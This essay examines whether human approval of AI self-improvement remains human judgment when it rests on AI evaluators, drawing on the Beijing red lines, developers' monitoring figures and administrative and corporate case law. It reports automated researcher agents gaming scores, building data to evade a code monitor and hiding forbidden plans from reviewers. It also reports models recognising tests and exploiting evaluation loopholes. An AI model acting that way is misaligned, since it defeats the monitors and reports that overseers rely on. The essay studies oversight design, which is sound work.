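# Whether human sign-off that rests on AI-assisted evaluation is still human judgment

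## The approval requirement and the role AI evaluators now play

Some proposed limits on AI development would forbid an AI system from improving itself or building its own successor unless a human approves. The approver is the person or panel whose consent the rule requires, and the sign-off is the recorded act of consent, whatever reasoning led to it. Proponents hope these rules will ensure that someone can refuse each new generation of AI systems before it is built.

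An approver learns very little by looking at an AI model directly, because it is a file of many billions of numbers and nobody can yet predict its behaviour by reading them. Approvers therefore depend on tests, in which somebody puts the model in a situation, records what it does, grades the record and reports the result. AI developers now give much of that work to other AI systems. The people who sign off may see only the final report, and people disagree about whether their approval is then still a human judgment.

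The question is older than AI. Ministers sign letters that officials drafted, directors vote on papers that management prepared, and courts have had to rule on when such approval counts as a decision. Legislators and judges made most of the relevant law for ministers, company directors, judges, arbitrators and data controllers (the organisations that decide how to use personal data), so it applies only partly to the approval of an AI model.

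### The Beijing wording

The approval requirement comes from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, says they discussed the risks on one day and presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials the next. The proposals were red lines, things no AI system should do or be able to do. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forbids a system to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so it applies to a model that trains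 its successor without changing itself.

The statement does not define approval. The word "explicit" rules out consent by silence but very little else. The statement does not specify who may approve, whether one approval may cover a whole programme of updates, how large a change must be to count as improvement, or what the approver must have read. "Assistance" is just as vague, since an engineer can assist in some sense by either starting the training run or designing it.

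The same scientists recommended investment in "automating model evaluation with appropriate human oversight" so that tests would keep pace with development. They seem to have expected approvers to work from automated evaluations, but they did not say how far. Another of their red lines is that no system should be able to consistently make its designers or regulators misunderstand how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. If a system misled its approver, the approval would presumably not count. But that red line does not cover the more ordinary case in which the evaluation is wrong even though no system misled anyone.

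Legislators have since written rules that affect the same decision. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The two American laws, whose texts are nearly identical, require developers of the most advanced models to review whether their safeguards are adequate as part of deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. That clause doesn't specify who makes the decision. The laws also set no minimum standard for the plan that a developer must publish and follow. Companies that sign the European code must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This disclosure requirement doesn't limit how much an approver may rely on AI evaluation.

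The in-house decision matters because it comes before public release. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a model can help build its successor, a sign-off at public release may come after the step that the Beijing scientists wanted a person to control.

### What an AI evaluator does

An AI evaluator is an AI system that tests, grades, monitors or summarises the behaviour of another AI system. Some evaluators write the tests by inventing a situation, then play the user or the other parties in it and try to draw out bad behaviour over several turns. Others read the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did in one test, and grade it against written criteria. A monitor works while the other system is acting and can block a step before it takes effect. An evaluator can also write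 the summary that a human eventually reads.

The evaluation chain is the sequence of assessments, made by humans or AI systems, on which a sign-off rests. Mistakes made early in the chain affect the later assessments. A grader cannot mark a behaviour that the tests never provoked, and a summary writer working only from the grades will not mention a behaviour that the grader missed. The person signing off cannot tell from the summary whether a problem was missed or never existed.

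In a hypothetical case, an AI system proposes an update to the model it runs on. An AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks by itself, writes the tests. A second model grades the 10,000 transcripts the tests produce, and a third turns the grades into a 12-page report that recommends going ahead. Three people receive the report and approve the update after an hour.

Reading all 10,000 transcripts at three minutes each would take the panel 500 hours, or about four working weeks for each of its three members. If they ignored the report and spent the whole hour reading transcripts drawn at random, they would read 60 between them. If the updated model does something dangerous in 100 of the 10,000 transcripts, they would have about a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it does so in 10, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent would mean reading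 some 2,600 transcripts, which would take 130 hours. These figures also assume that the reader recognises the danger on sight. At this scale the panel has to trust some part of the evaluation that it has not checked itself, and the argument is about what kind of trust leaves the decision with the panel.

### Reliance, delegation and the rubber stamp

Suppose the three approvers treat the report as evidence. One asks why the grader passed a batch of odd-looking transcripts, another asks what the tests left out, and they would withhold approval if the answers were poor. They are relying on the report, since they use its assessment as an input but still make the decision themselves.

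Now suppose the approvers agreed beforehand to follow whatever the model's report recommended. They have then delegated the decision to the model, even though they signed it. Delegation can be deliberate, and even wise if the delegate is better at the task, but delegating to a model is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires human approval.

A rubber stamp is a sign-off that the approver would have given whatever the assessment's merits. If the company had already announced a launch date and the panel would have signed off regardless of the report, neither the panel nor the model made the decision based on the evidence. Delegation and rubber-stamping can overlap. If a panel leaves its decision to the model that wrote the report and signs without looking, it has delegated the decision, and its signature, considered on its own, is a rubber stamp.

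All of these panels leave the same paperwork, which shows one report, one hour and three signatures. They differ in what the members would have done if the evidence had been worse, but a signature does not record that. Lawyers and engineers who want approval to be meaningful therefore keep proposing ways to infer this indirectly from the reasons members give, the time they spend, or the number of times they refuse.

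### What developers do now

Most of what is known about present practice comes from what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has released some specific figures, but they cannot be generalized to the whole industry.

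Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the company as delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. This gives anyone who wants the work to go faster a reason to automate the review as well.

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside figures on agent oversight and computing power. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. AI has no part in the work at AL0, does large chunks under close human direction at AL3, completes most of a task from a high-level prompt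 under human supervision at AL4, and works with no human in the loop at AL5. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August Claude worked at AL4 on 26 per cent of the measured work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and at AL3 or higher on more than 90 per cent. Anthropic placed no area at AL5.

Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate how far Claude leads its AI R&D work, based on internal records that included Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The index doesn't approve anything, but a regulator checking how close the company had come to the Beijing red line would naturally consult it, and would then be relying on an AI evaluator before any model update came up for approval. AL4 also leaves open whether human sign-off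 is still human judgment, since a person who "supervises" may be relying on Claude's work or may have delegated the task and supervise in name only.

The oversight figures have the same funnel shape as the invented case, on a far larger scale. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked every action before execution and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, it flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for additional automated review, and about 50 a week reached people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts in every thousand. If both figures hold, the agents produced between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and people saw about one in every one to two million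 by this route.

That may well be a sensible use of scarce attention, since the 50 are the highest-priority cases and a random sample of the same size would almost certainly turn up less. But the reviewers' picture of the agents depends on how the automated system sets its priorities, and they do not see a fault that it gives a low priority. The figures also concern monitors and transcripts, so they show how much assessment machines perform but very little about who approves a new model or what they read before approving it.

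Evidence from people has its own weaknesses. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of model use, which METR found gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. An approver who rejected every AI evaluation and asked the staff instead would not obviously be better informed.

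Approvers may also have less time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on inside access, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main estimate that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the gain. If models improve twice as fast, approval decisions are likely to come sooner, each with many transcripts to review.

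### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a closer view of an evaluation chain. Two of its authors are from Anthropic or its fellows programme. The team built agents that run on Claude Opus 4.8 and try to train bad behaviour out of other models. The ten behaviours they chose include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. In the main experiments, the agents worked on small models with publicly available weights.

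Four agents begin a run by surveying the literature. Five researcher agents then work in parallel on a single behaviour. Each chooses a method and writes it up as a short paper before any results exist. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and approves it only if the training data does not come from the agent or another leading model, contains no test material, and does not derive in any way from a larger model. Another monitor compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if the two differ in substance. Approved code trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate evaluator scores the result. The agent then tries again, for up to 48 hours.

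The score on each benchmark, or standard set of tests, is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Here the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect score. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks, so a method gets zero overall if it fails to improve on even one benchmark. Some benchmarks use fixed scoring rules, while on others a language model grades the answers. A method also fails if it clearly damages the model's general ability in mathematics, knowledge or following instructions.

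For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. On the seven behaviours the researchers addressed, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

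A language model gives every approval in this loop. The loop has no approver in the sense defined above, because no human consents to any particular method before it runs. The human researchers had earlier chosen and validated the benchmarks, written the monitor's rules and had the operating system keep the unseen tests out of the agents' reach. They decided what would count as success and delegated the approval of each method. That division of labour is reasonable for experiments on small models, but it would be strange to call it "explicit human approval" if the system were training its own successor.

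In one experiment that came close to that situation, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to 65 per cent on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The audit tool, Petri, simulates adversarial situations to draw out misconduct. One AI system therefore improved a more capable one, and success was measured by an automated audit. The team notes that the result covers only the ten behaviours and does not show that the model is aligned overall.

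The study also compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and performance was about the same. If that holds more widely, a developer could meet the Beijing requirement of human assistance with a contribution that makes no difference to performance. In this study, the human assistance that mattered was the choice of tests.

The agents also cheated sometimes. After the runs, an automated monitor checked the records of all 1,601 methods and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full, confirming cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model so that noise might raise its score. In ten, it built training data to mimic a benchmark while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some cases overlap). None of the 39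 was among the methods the team reported as its best. But the 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitoring caught, and the same model committed and confirmed the cases, so the review may have missed others because of shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that one that tried harder could tamper with the scoring.

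They also limit their claim to problems with a ready measure of success. Where no such measure exists, Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect automated research to contain systematic errors that humans and agents both miss, even if no agent attempts sabotage, which would leave the developer confident in a wrong conclusion. Tests are not getting easier to trust either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A panel reading a 12-page report has to ask whether the model behaves well in general or only when tested, and it is likely to rely on another model's assessment for the answer.

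### Four answers

Whether the panel in the invented case exercised human judgment depends on what one thinks approval is for, and there are four main views. The first is that an accountable person's approval is enough, because the three members answer for the update and may inform themselves however they choose. The second, more demanding view is that the approver must weigh the matter personally, which an hour with a summary may not allow. The third is that the law should set conditions for the human involvement, such as competence, time and a real power to refuse, and that a sign-off meeting them is acceptable. The fourth is that relying on an AI evaluator is sound when somebody has properly vetted it, so having good grounds to trust the evaluator matters more than reading the transcripts.

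## The view that an accountable person's approval is enough

Nobody who runs a large institution redoes their advisers' work. A health minister approves a vaccine without repeating the trial, and a board approves the annual accounts without counting the stock. If approval were valid only when the approver had personally worked through the evidence, ministries and companies could approve very little. Defenders of this view conclude that a sign-off counts as human judgment if the person who signed had the authority to refuse and will answer for the result.

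On this view, the three-member panel in the invented case has done what the rule requires. Its members could have stopped the update but let it go ahead, and if the updated model does harm, everybody knows who approved it. The view is also practical, because an inspector can confirm that an authorised person signed but can hardly confirm that the person thought carefully. Courts and legislators have accepted versions of it for ministers, regulators and company directors, though most have attached limits.

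### Officials who act as the minister

The leading English case is Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works (1943), in which a company challenged an order requisitioning its factory during the war. According to *The grounds of challenge*, a chapter on administrative law from Hong Kong, legislation gave the power to the First Commissioner of Works, a minister, but an assistant secretary in the ministry had made the decision. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers had too many statutory functions to exercise them all in person, and that officials normally acted under their authority. In law the official's decision was the minister's own, and the minister had to answer for it in Parliament. A minister who gave an important matter to somebody too junior to handle it would have to answer for that choice too.

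According to the extract in *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, a case note, Greene held that a court could check whether an order fell within the minister's power and whether the minister used that power in good faith, but not whether the order was reasonable. English judges have since gone further, partly relying on a later judgment by Greene. But in 1943 he was relying on Parliament to judge the merits, so his argument applies only where the approver actually answers to somebody.

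Carltona would permit too much if it applied directly to the panel. The minister did not need to read the assistant secretary's papers or even know that the factory existed, which is delegation, because somebody else made the decision. If the same rule covered AI evaluators, a developer could let a model approve its own successor and record the decision as the panel's, even though the requirement of explicit human approval was written to prevent this.

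Greene's reasoning does not go that far. He was describing "responsible officials", people whom a minister could instruct, question and discipline. The company did get a decision from a human, though not the one named in the regulation. For AI, his reasoning supports a more modest claim, that a panel could leave the reading of transcripts to engineers and treat their work as its own, provided somebody senior answered for the choice of engineers.

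### What a court may ask the decider

An American case from two years earlier concerned a different question, whether people affected by a decision can make an official explain how he studied the evidence. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates for the market agencies at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies challenged him for years, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court four times while a lower court held more than half a million dollars in disputed charges. By the end, the record ran to 1,340 printed pages and thousands of pages of exhibits. The lower court let the agencies question the Secretary about how much of the record he had studied and how he had consulted his subordinates. The agencies emphasised a memorandum in their favour that one of his officials had written and he had disregarded.

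In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the Secretary of Agriculture should never have been questioned about how he reached his decision. Frankfurter reasoned that the Secretary's proceeding resembled a judge's, and that questioning a judge this way would destroy judicial responsibility. He presumed that cabinet officers, like judges, were people "of conscience and intellectual discipline" who could decide a case fairly.

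If the panel had the same protection, it could sign after an hour and no court could ask how many of the 10,000 transcripts it had opened. But Morgan limits only what outsiders may ask, and the Secretary's duties stayed the same. In 1936, earlier in the same litigation, the Court had required the officer who decides to consider the evidence, and the rival view starts from that requirement.

The justices also had other ways to tell whether the Secretary had done his job. He had published elaborate findings, and the Court checked that they took account of the agencies' evidence that conditions had changed after 1933. In Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v Volpe (1971), the Court later left room to question officials who had made no formal findings, or against whom there was strong evidence of bad faith. The invented panel wrote no findings and received no evidence from opponents, so a ban on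 asking about its members' reasoning would protect a decision they had rubber-stamped just as well as one they had made carefully.

### A private company's figures and a public agency's approval

The closest parallel to a panel signing off on somebody else's assessment comes from a dispute about American telephone bills. Telecommunications carriers pay into a Universal Service Fund, which subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the share of revenue that they must pay, called the contribution factor:

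contribution factor = projected expenses of the Fund / projected revenue of the contributing carriers

If the factor is 25 per cent, a carrier that expects $100 million in revenue pays $25 million and may pass the cost on to its customers.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025) describes where the two numbers come from. The Universal Service Administrative Company, a private non-profit owned by an association of carriers, supplies both. It calculates the revenue figure by adding up forecasts from the carriers. The expense figure takes more work because the company must estimate what each subsidy programme will cost, although FCC rules already fix who is eligible and how to calculate the subsidies. The company must report expenses at least 60 days before the quarter begins and revenues at least 30 days before. The FCC then publishes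 the factor and has 14 days to change it. If the FCC does nothing in that time, the factor is "deemed approved" under its regulations.

For the quarter that led to the lawsuit, the FCC proposed a factor of 25.2 per cent on 13 December 2021. The non-profit Consumers' Research, a carrier and several consumers asked for 0 per cent, arguing that the whole scheme was unconstitutional. The FCC took no further action, and the proposed factor went into effect.

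The challengers won in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Judge Oldham (2024), in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission*, wrote for nine of the sixteen judges that in practice the private company set the charge, "subject only to FCC's rubber stamp". He found that the FCC had never made a substantive change to the company's figures before the litigation. The FCC claimed three changes, but one rounded a rate because some carriers' computers could not handle five decimal places, and the FCC had not initiated the other two. The FCC had no documented process for checking the company's work. The challengers also said, and the FCC did not dispute, that the agency approved the figures only days before the new quarter. Oldham doubted that it had a real choice by then.

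Under Oldham's test, a government can lawfully use private help only if its officials have final authority, actually exercise it, and closely supervise the private body. Formal approval was not enough for him. He wanted the agency to "do something to demonstrate that it applied its independent judgment". He compared treating the agency's silence as approval to a law that lets Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, set the defence budget unless Congress intervenes. His court struck down the scheme because of the combination of the company's role and the broad power Congress had given the FCC, not because of the company's role alone.

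The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion started from two coal cases. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their whole industry. In 1940 it upheld a revised law under which boards of coal companies could only propose prices, which a government agency approved, rejected or changed. Kagan likened the telephone scheme to the second law. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget, and anyone aggrieved by the company's actions can ask the FCC to consider the matter afresh. The company may not make policy, and if the rules are unclear, it must ask the FCC.

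Kagan thought the challengers had misunderstood the approval by silence. In her account, the FCC first reviews the projections and revises them if necessary, then calculates the factor and publishes it. The 14 days only give it a last chance to change its mind, so any silence comes after the FCC has already made its decision.

She then addressed the complaint that this approval was automatic. How often the FCC revised the figures did not matter legally, because they could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". One reason not to rely on the approval rate is that it is hard to interpret. The FCC might leave the figures alone because nobody there reads them. But former commissioners told the Court that the company shares its projections informally before submitting them, so the two may already have settled their disagreements. The company's task may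 also be so narrow that there is rarely much to dispute.

Kagan's ruling supports the first view more directly than any other judgment discussed here. Oldham wanted evidence that the agency had used its power, but Kagan required only that the agency had kept it. She took her account of the FCC's review largely from the regulations and did not need to find that anyone at the agency had checked a particular figure. Her ruling settles the constitutional question but not every question about the company. *Petitioners Brief*, which a litigant filed after the ruling, argues that the FCC had no statutory authority to create or appoint the company. *Consumers Research Reply Brief*, which Consumers' Research filed in April 2026, belongs to another case.

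By Kagan's test, the decision is still the panel's, because the update cannot go ahead without the panel's signatures. A panel that had approved every update for two years would also pass. A panel whose members had agreed in advance to sign whatever the model recommended would apparently pass too, as long as they could still change their minds. The test is good at identifying who has the power to refuse, but it cannot distinguish relying on the model from delegating the decision to it.

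That may be acceptable for telephone subsidies, where the private company mostly adds and estimates under detailed formulas. An AI evaluator often does much more of the judging. When it grades a transcript as deceptive or harmless, it decides part of the question the panel is supposed to decide. A developer could reduce the evaluator's share of the judgment by copying the FCC's rule about unclear cases and requiring the grader to send a person any transcript its criteria don't cover.

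Mistakes are also easier to repair in the FCC's case, because a new contribution factor replaces the old one after three months. Withdrawing a model that has helped build its successor may not undo all of its effects. The constitutional rule exists to stop private parties from governing other people, while the Beijing red line is meant to let a person stop a dangerous step, which the person can do only after finding out about the danger. The red line also requires explicit approval, so it would rule out a 14-day silence clause unless a recorded human decision came first, as Kagan held it had at the FCC.

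### Directors and their experts

Company law is more directly relevant to AI developers, whose boards may be asked to approve a new model. Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers good-faith reliance on an outside expert if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care.

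The legislators had human advisers in mind, and an AI evaluator is not an officer, an employee or any other kind of person. Directors would more plausibly claim to have relied on the company's records, or on the engineer who ran the evaluator and presented its results, in which case the engineer's own knowledge becomes important.

In Smith v Van Gorkom (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of the Trans Union Corporation had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive, had asked them in September 1980 to sell it for $55 a share. They agreed at a two-hour meeting after he had spoken for about 20 minutes. They had not seen the merger agreement, and nobody had valued the company. The court held that they could not rely on his talk as a report under section 141(e), because he knew too little about the agreement and the basis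 for the price. It expected them to ask where the price had come from, though it did not require an outside valuation.

The invented panel is in a better position because it has a written report on the right subject. But if the engineer who presents the 12 pages has read no transcripts and does not know how often the grader misses a dangerous transcript, the engineer is relaying a pass rate much as Van Gorkom relayed a price. The panel could discover this in a minute or two by asking how anyone had tested the grader, so lack of time would be a poor excuse for not asking.

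In Brehm v Eisner (2000) the same court set out what a shareholder must show to defeat a board's reliance on an expert. Disney's board had approved an employment contract under which the company's president, Michael Ovitz, left after 14 months with a severance package that the shareholders valued at about $140 million. The compensation expert who advised the board later wrote that he wished he had worked out what an early dismissal would cost. The court held that the shareholders' complaint was still inadequate, and it listed six grounds, any one of which could have succeeded. The right-hand column below applies these grounds to the panel.

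| Ground in Brehm for defeating reliance | What it could look like for the panel |
|---|---|
| The directors did not in fact rely on the expert | The launch date was fixed, and the members would have signed whatever the report contained |
| Their reliance was not in good faith | A member knew that the tests left out a suspected fault and kept quiet |
| They did not reasonably believe that the advice fell within the expert's competence | The developer had checked the grader only on short conversations, and the panel knew it was now grading long autonomous tasks |
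| Nobody chose the expert with reasonable care, and the directors were to blame | The panel accepted the nearest available model without asking for a comparison |
| The directors overlooked something so obvious, important and easily available that this was gross negligence whatever the expert advised | The report stated that the grader had failed to open 2,000 of the 10,000 files, and nobody asked about them |
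| The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud | Hard to translate, since waste concerns the company's money and the panel is guarding against harm to outsiders |

The first ground is the most important here. A director who would have signed anyway has not relied on the expert, so a statute that protects reliance does not protect that director. Even Delaware's generous rule therefore depends partly on what went on in the approver's mind. The rule also decides only when shareholders can hold directors liable. Even if a panel escaped liability on all six grounds, it might still be unclear whether it had given the human approval that a red line requires.

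Australian law requires more of directors, at least for company accounts. In ASIC v Healey (2011) the country's corporate regulator sued the directors of Centro, a group that owned shopping centres. They had approved accounts for 2007 that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees worth about US$1.75 billion. The directors argued that they were entitled to rely on management and the auditors, who had also missed the errors. Justice John Middleton of the Federal Court disagreed, ruling that each director had to read and understand the accounts and compare them with what he already knew about the company. These directors knew, or should have known, that large loans were about to fall due. Middleton also gave little weight to complaints about the volume of board papers, because a board can control the information it receives.

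Under a Healey rule, the panel would have to read all 12 pages carefully, but not the 10,000 transcripts. If a member remembered that an earlier version of the model had tried to get past its monitor, and the report listed no such attempts, the member would have to ask why. The panel could also send the report back and demand one that showed the doubtful cases.

The analogy with Healey fails, though, when reviewers have no independent knowledge of what they are approving. Centro's directors could have caught the error because they had learned about the loans from elsewhere, but a panel member may know nothing about the updated model except what the AI evaluators have reported. Careful reading would then catch contradictions within the report, but not a danger that the evaluators had missed.

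### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has made the best-known objection to relying on a named human in this way. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The system and the company that built it then escape blame. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators took much of the blame. A light on their control panel had led them to believe that a valve was shut, but the light showed only that the signal to shut it had been sent.

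A summary reporting that no dangerous behaviour was found has a similar weakness, because it shows what the grader recorded, which may differ from what the model did. If the summary is wrong, the developer can point to three signatures, and the choice of grader, which may have mattered far more, gets less attention. On Elish's argument, an accountable approver can leave the public worse off than no approver, because without one it would be plain that the company had let the system approve itself.

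Defenders of the first view can reply that accountability matters before anything goes wrong, because people who expect to answer for a failure have a reason to ask for better tests and to refuse to sign off without them. They can also answer for what they did control, as Greene's minister answered for giving a job to somebody too junior.

The reply can be put as a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that the update does harm and the approver has to pay for it, and let L be the approver's personal loss in that event. A further check would cost the approver c and lower the chance to q. A purely self-interested approver will demand the check if

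(p − q) × L > c

If the approver stands to lose $1 million and the check would cut the chance of that loss from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the check is worth $15,000 to the approver. That is slightly more than the $13,000 cost of the 130 hours of transcript reading worked out earlier, at $100 an hour. So the reply to Elish is a good one where better evidence exists and is affordable.

It works less well when the harm is large. If the failure would cost the public $1 billion, the same check is worth $15 million to the public, but the approver still values it at $15,000, because people cannot lose more than they have. In practice L may be even smaller. A year after Van Gorkom, Delaware's legislature allowed companies to free their directors from paying damages for merely careless decisions, and many companies did so. In Healey the court declared that the non-executive directors had broken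 the law but did not fine or ban them.

The approver can also lower p without making the model any safer, since p depends on being blamed as well as on the harm. A second AI-written report or a lawyer's letter might be enough to lower it. Several of the Brehm grounds are easier to resist with extensive documentation, so an approver advised by lawyers may well ask for documents that would look good in court before asking for tests that might stop the update.

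When better evidence is unavailable, q equals p and the left-hand side is zero. No penalty can make an approver obtain a test that nobody knows how to build. This could realistically happen if the updated model behaves well only when it detects a test, a risk that the findings of Bengio and colleagues make hard to dismiss. The panel might then learn very little from reading thousands more transcripts from the same tests.

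Liability can then affect only the decision whether to sign. A worried approver might refuse, and supporters of a red line could reasonably count that as a success, since the rule would have stopped a step that nobody could show to be safe. But this safeguard works only if the approver can refuse without losing the job. Otherwise the developer can replace cautious approvers until it finds someone willing to sign. Heavy personal liability could make this worse, because the people most willing to take the job would tend to be those who underestimate the risk or have little to lose.

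The first view also requires approvers to answer to somebody. Ministers answer to Parliament, and shareholders can sue directors or vote them out. The Beijing statement doesn't specify whom approvers would answer to. If they are employees whom only the developer can discipline, they answer to the organisation that wants the update approved.

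## The view that the approver must weigh the matter personally

On the second view, an approver who signs without ever considering refusal has not exercised the power to approve, even if they have full authority to refuse and answer to an independent regulator for the result. A rule gives a power to a particular person because that person's judgment is supposed to affect the outcome. If the three panel members would have signed whatever the evidence showed, the developer could replace them with any three people willing to sign, and the same updates would go ahead.

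This argument is stronger for the Beijing red line than for many of a minister's powers. Voters may want a minister's name on a decision mainly so that they know whom to blame afterwards. The red line has to work beforehand, so it depends on approvers who are willing to refuse when they see signs of danger. On the second view, then, approvers exercise their power only when they respond to the reasons for and against approval, and a signature is merely evidence that they did.

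Serious proponents of this view accept that the approver can decide without reading everything. The hard question is how much of the work other people or machines may do first.

### The rule against redelegation

The old legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* says that a delegate cannot delegate. An official who holds a power under a statute received it from the legislature, and passing it on would give it to somebody the legislature did not choose. Mondaq's *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare* describes the Canadian version as a presumption with exceptions. The presumption does not cover purely administrative acts that need no significant discretion, and a statute can displace it expressly or by implication. Even then, the person who receives the power must work within standards that guide the decision. English law often avoids the problem through the Carltona principle, which treats decisions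 by a minister's officials as the minister's own.

Under the Canadian version, the panel could certainly let a machine run the tests and count the results. Deciding whether a transcript shows deception or a clumsy joke takes judgment, so it is harder to call administrative. A developer could fairly reply that the panel delegated only the grading and kept the approval, provided the panel can question the grades. But if the grades settle the outcome in practice, the panel has also delegated its discretion, and a rule requiring "explicit human approval" can hardly imply permission to do that.

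The stockyard agencies whose dispute with the Secretary of Agriculture ended in 1941 had won an earlier ruling on this point. They alleged that the Secretary signed the order fixing their rates without hearing or reading any of the evidence or considering their briefs. They said all he knew about the case came from talking to his staff without the agencies present. An acting secretary had heard the oral argument. The lower court struck out these allegations, so the agencies had no chance to prove them.

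The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The statute required a "full hearing" before the Secretary fixed rates, and Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the Court, held that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary had stated in his order that he had carefully considered the entire record. Hughes did not accept this as conclusive, because officials could otherwise defeat the statute's conditions "by mere assertion".

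Hughes required the officer who made the decision to consider and appraise the evidence himself. The Secretary did not have to sit through the testimony. An examiner could take it, competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, and the parties could argue in writing. The Court left open whether the Secretary could give the whole duty to an assistant, but if he could, the assistant would have to make the order as well as conduct the hearing. For the panel, this means the record should name whoever appraised the evidence. If a model did, the record would have to name the model, and anyone could see that the developer had crossed the red line.

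The case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court two years later, after the Secretary had testified that he had dipped into the evidence, read the agencies' briefs and conferred with his subordinates. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court struck down his order without deciding whether he had read enough. It did so because he had adopted findings prepared by the officials who had argued the government's side, without giving the agencies a chance to answer them.

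The panel's 12-page report is open to the same complaint if the team that wants the update also commissions the summary. The analogy with Morgan is weaker in another respect, because the agencies were parties with a statutory right to a hearing. Nobody in a developer's approval meeting is in that position, so nobody is there to object that the report is one-sided. The developer could address this by giving someone the job of arguing against the update.

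### An award with invented authorities

*Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports the first publicly known case of a court annulling an arbitral award because of AI-generated reasoning. Centre de Santé Osman, which houses adults in care, wanted about C$1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for places it had kept available between 2019 and 2022. The authority replied that their agreement allowed 90 days to give notice of a dispute, and that the notice had come nearly three years after the authority's final refusal. The arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties choose, was Michel Jeanniot. He heard the parties for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later.

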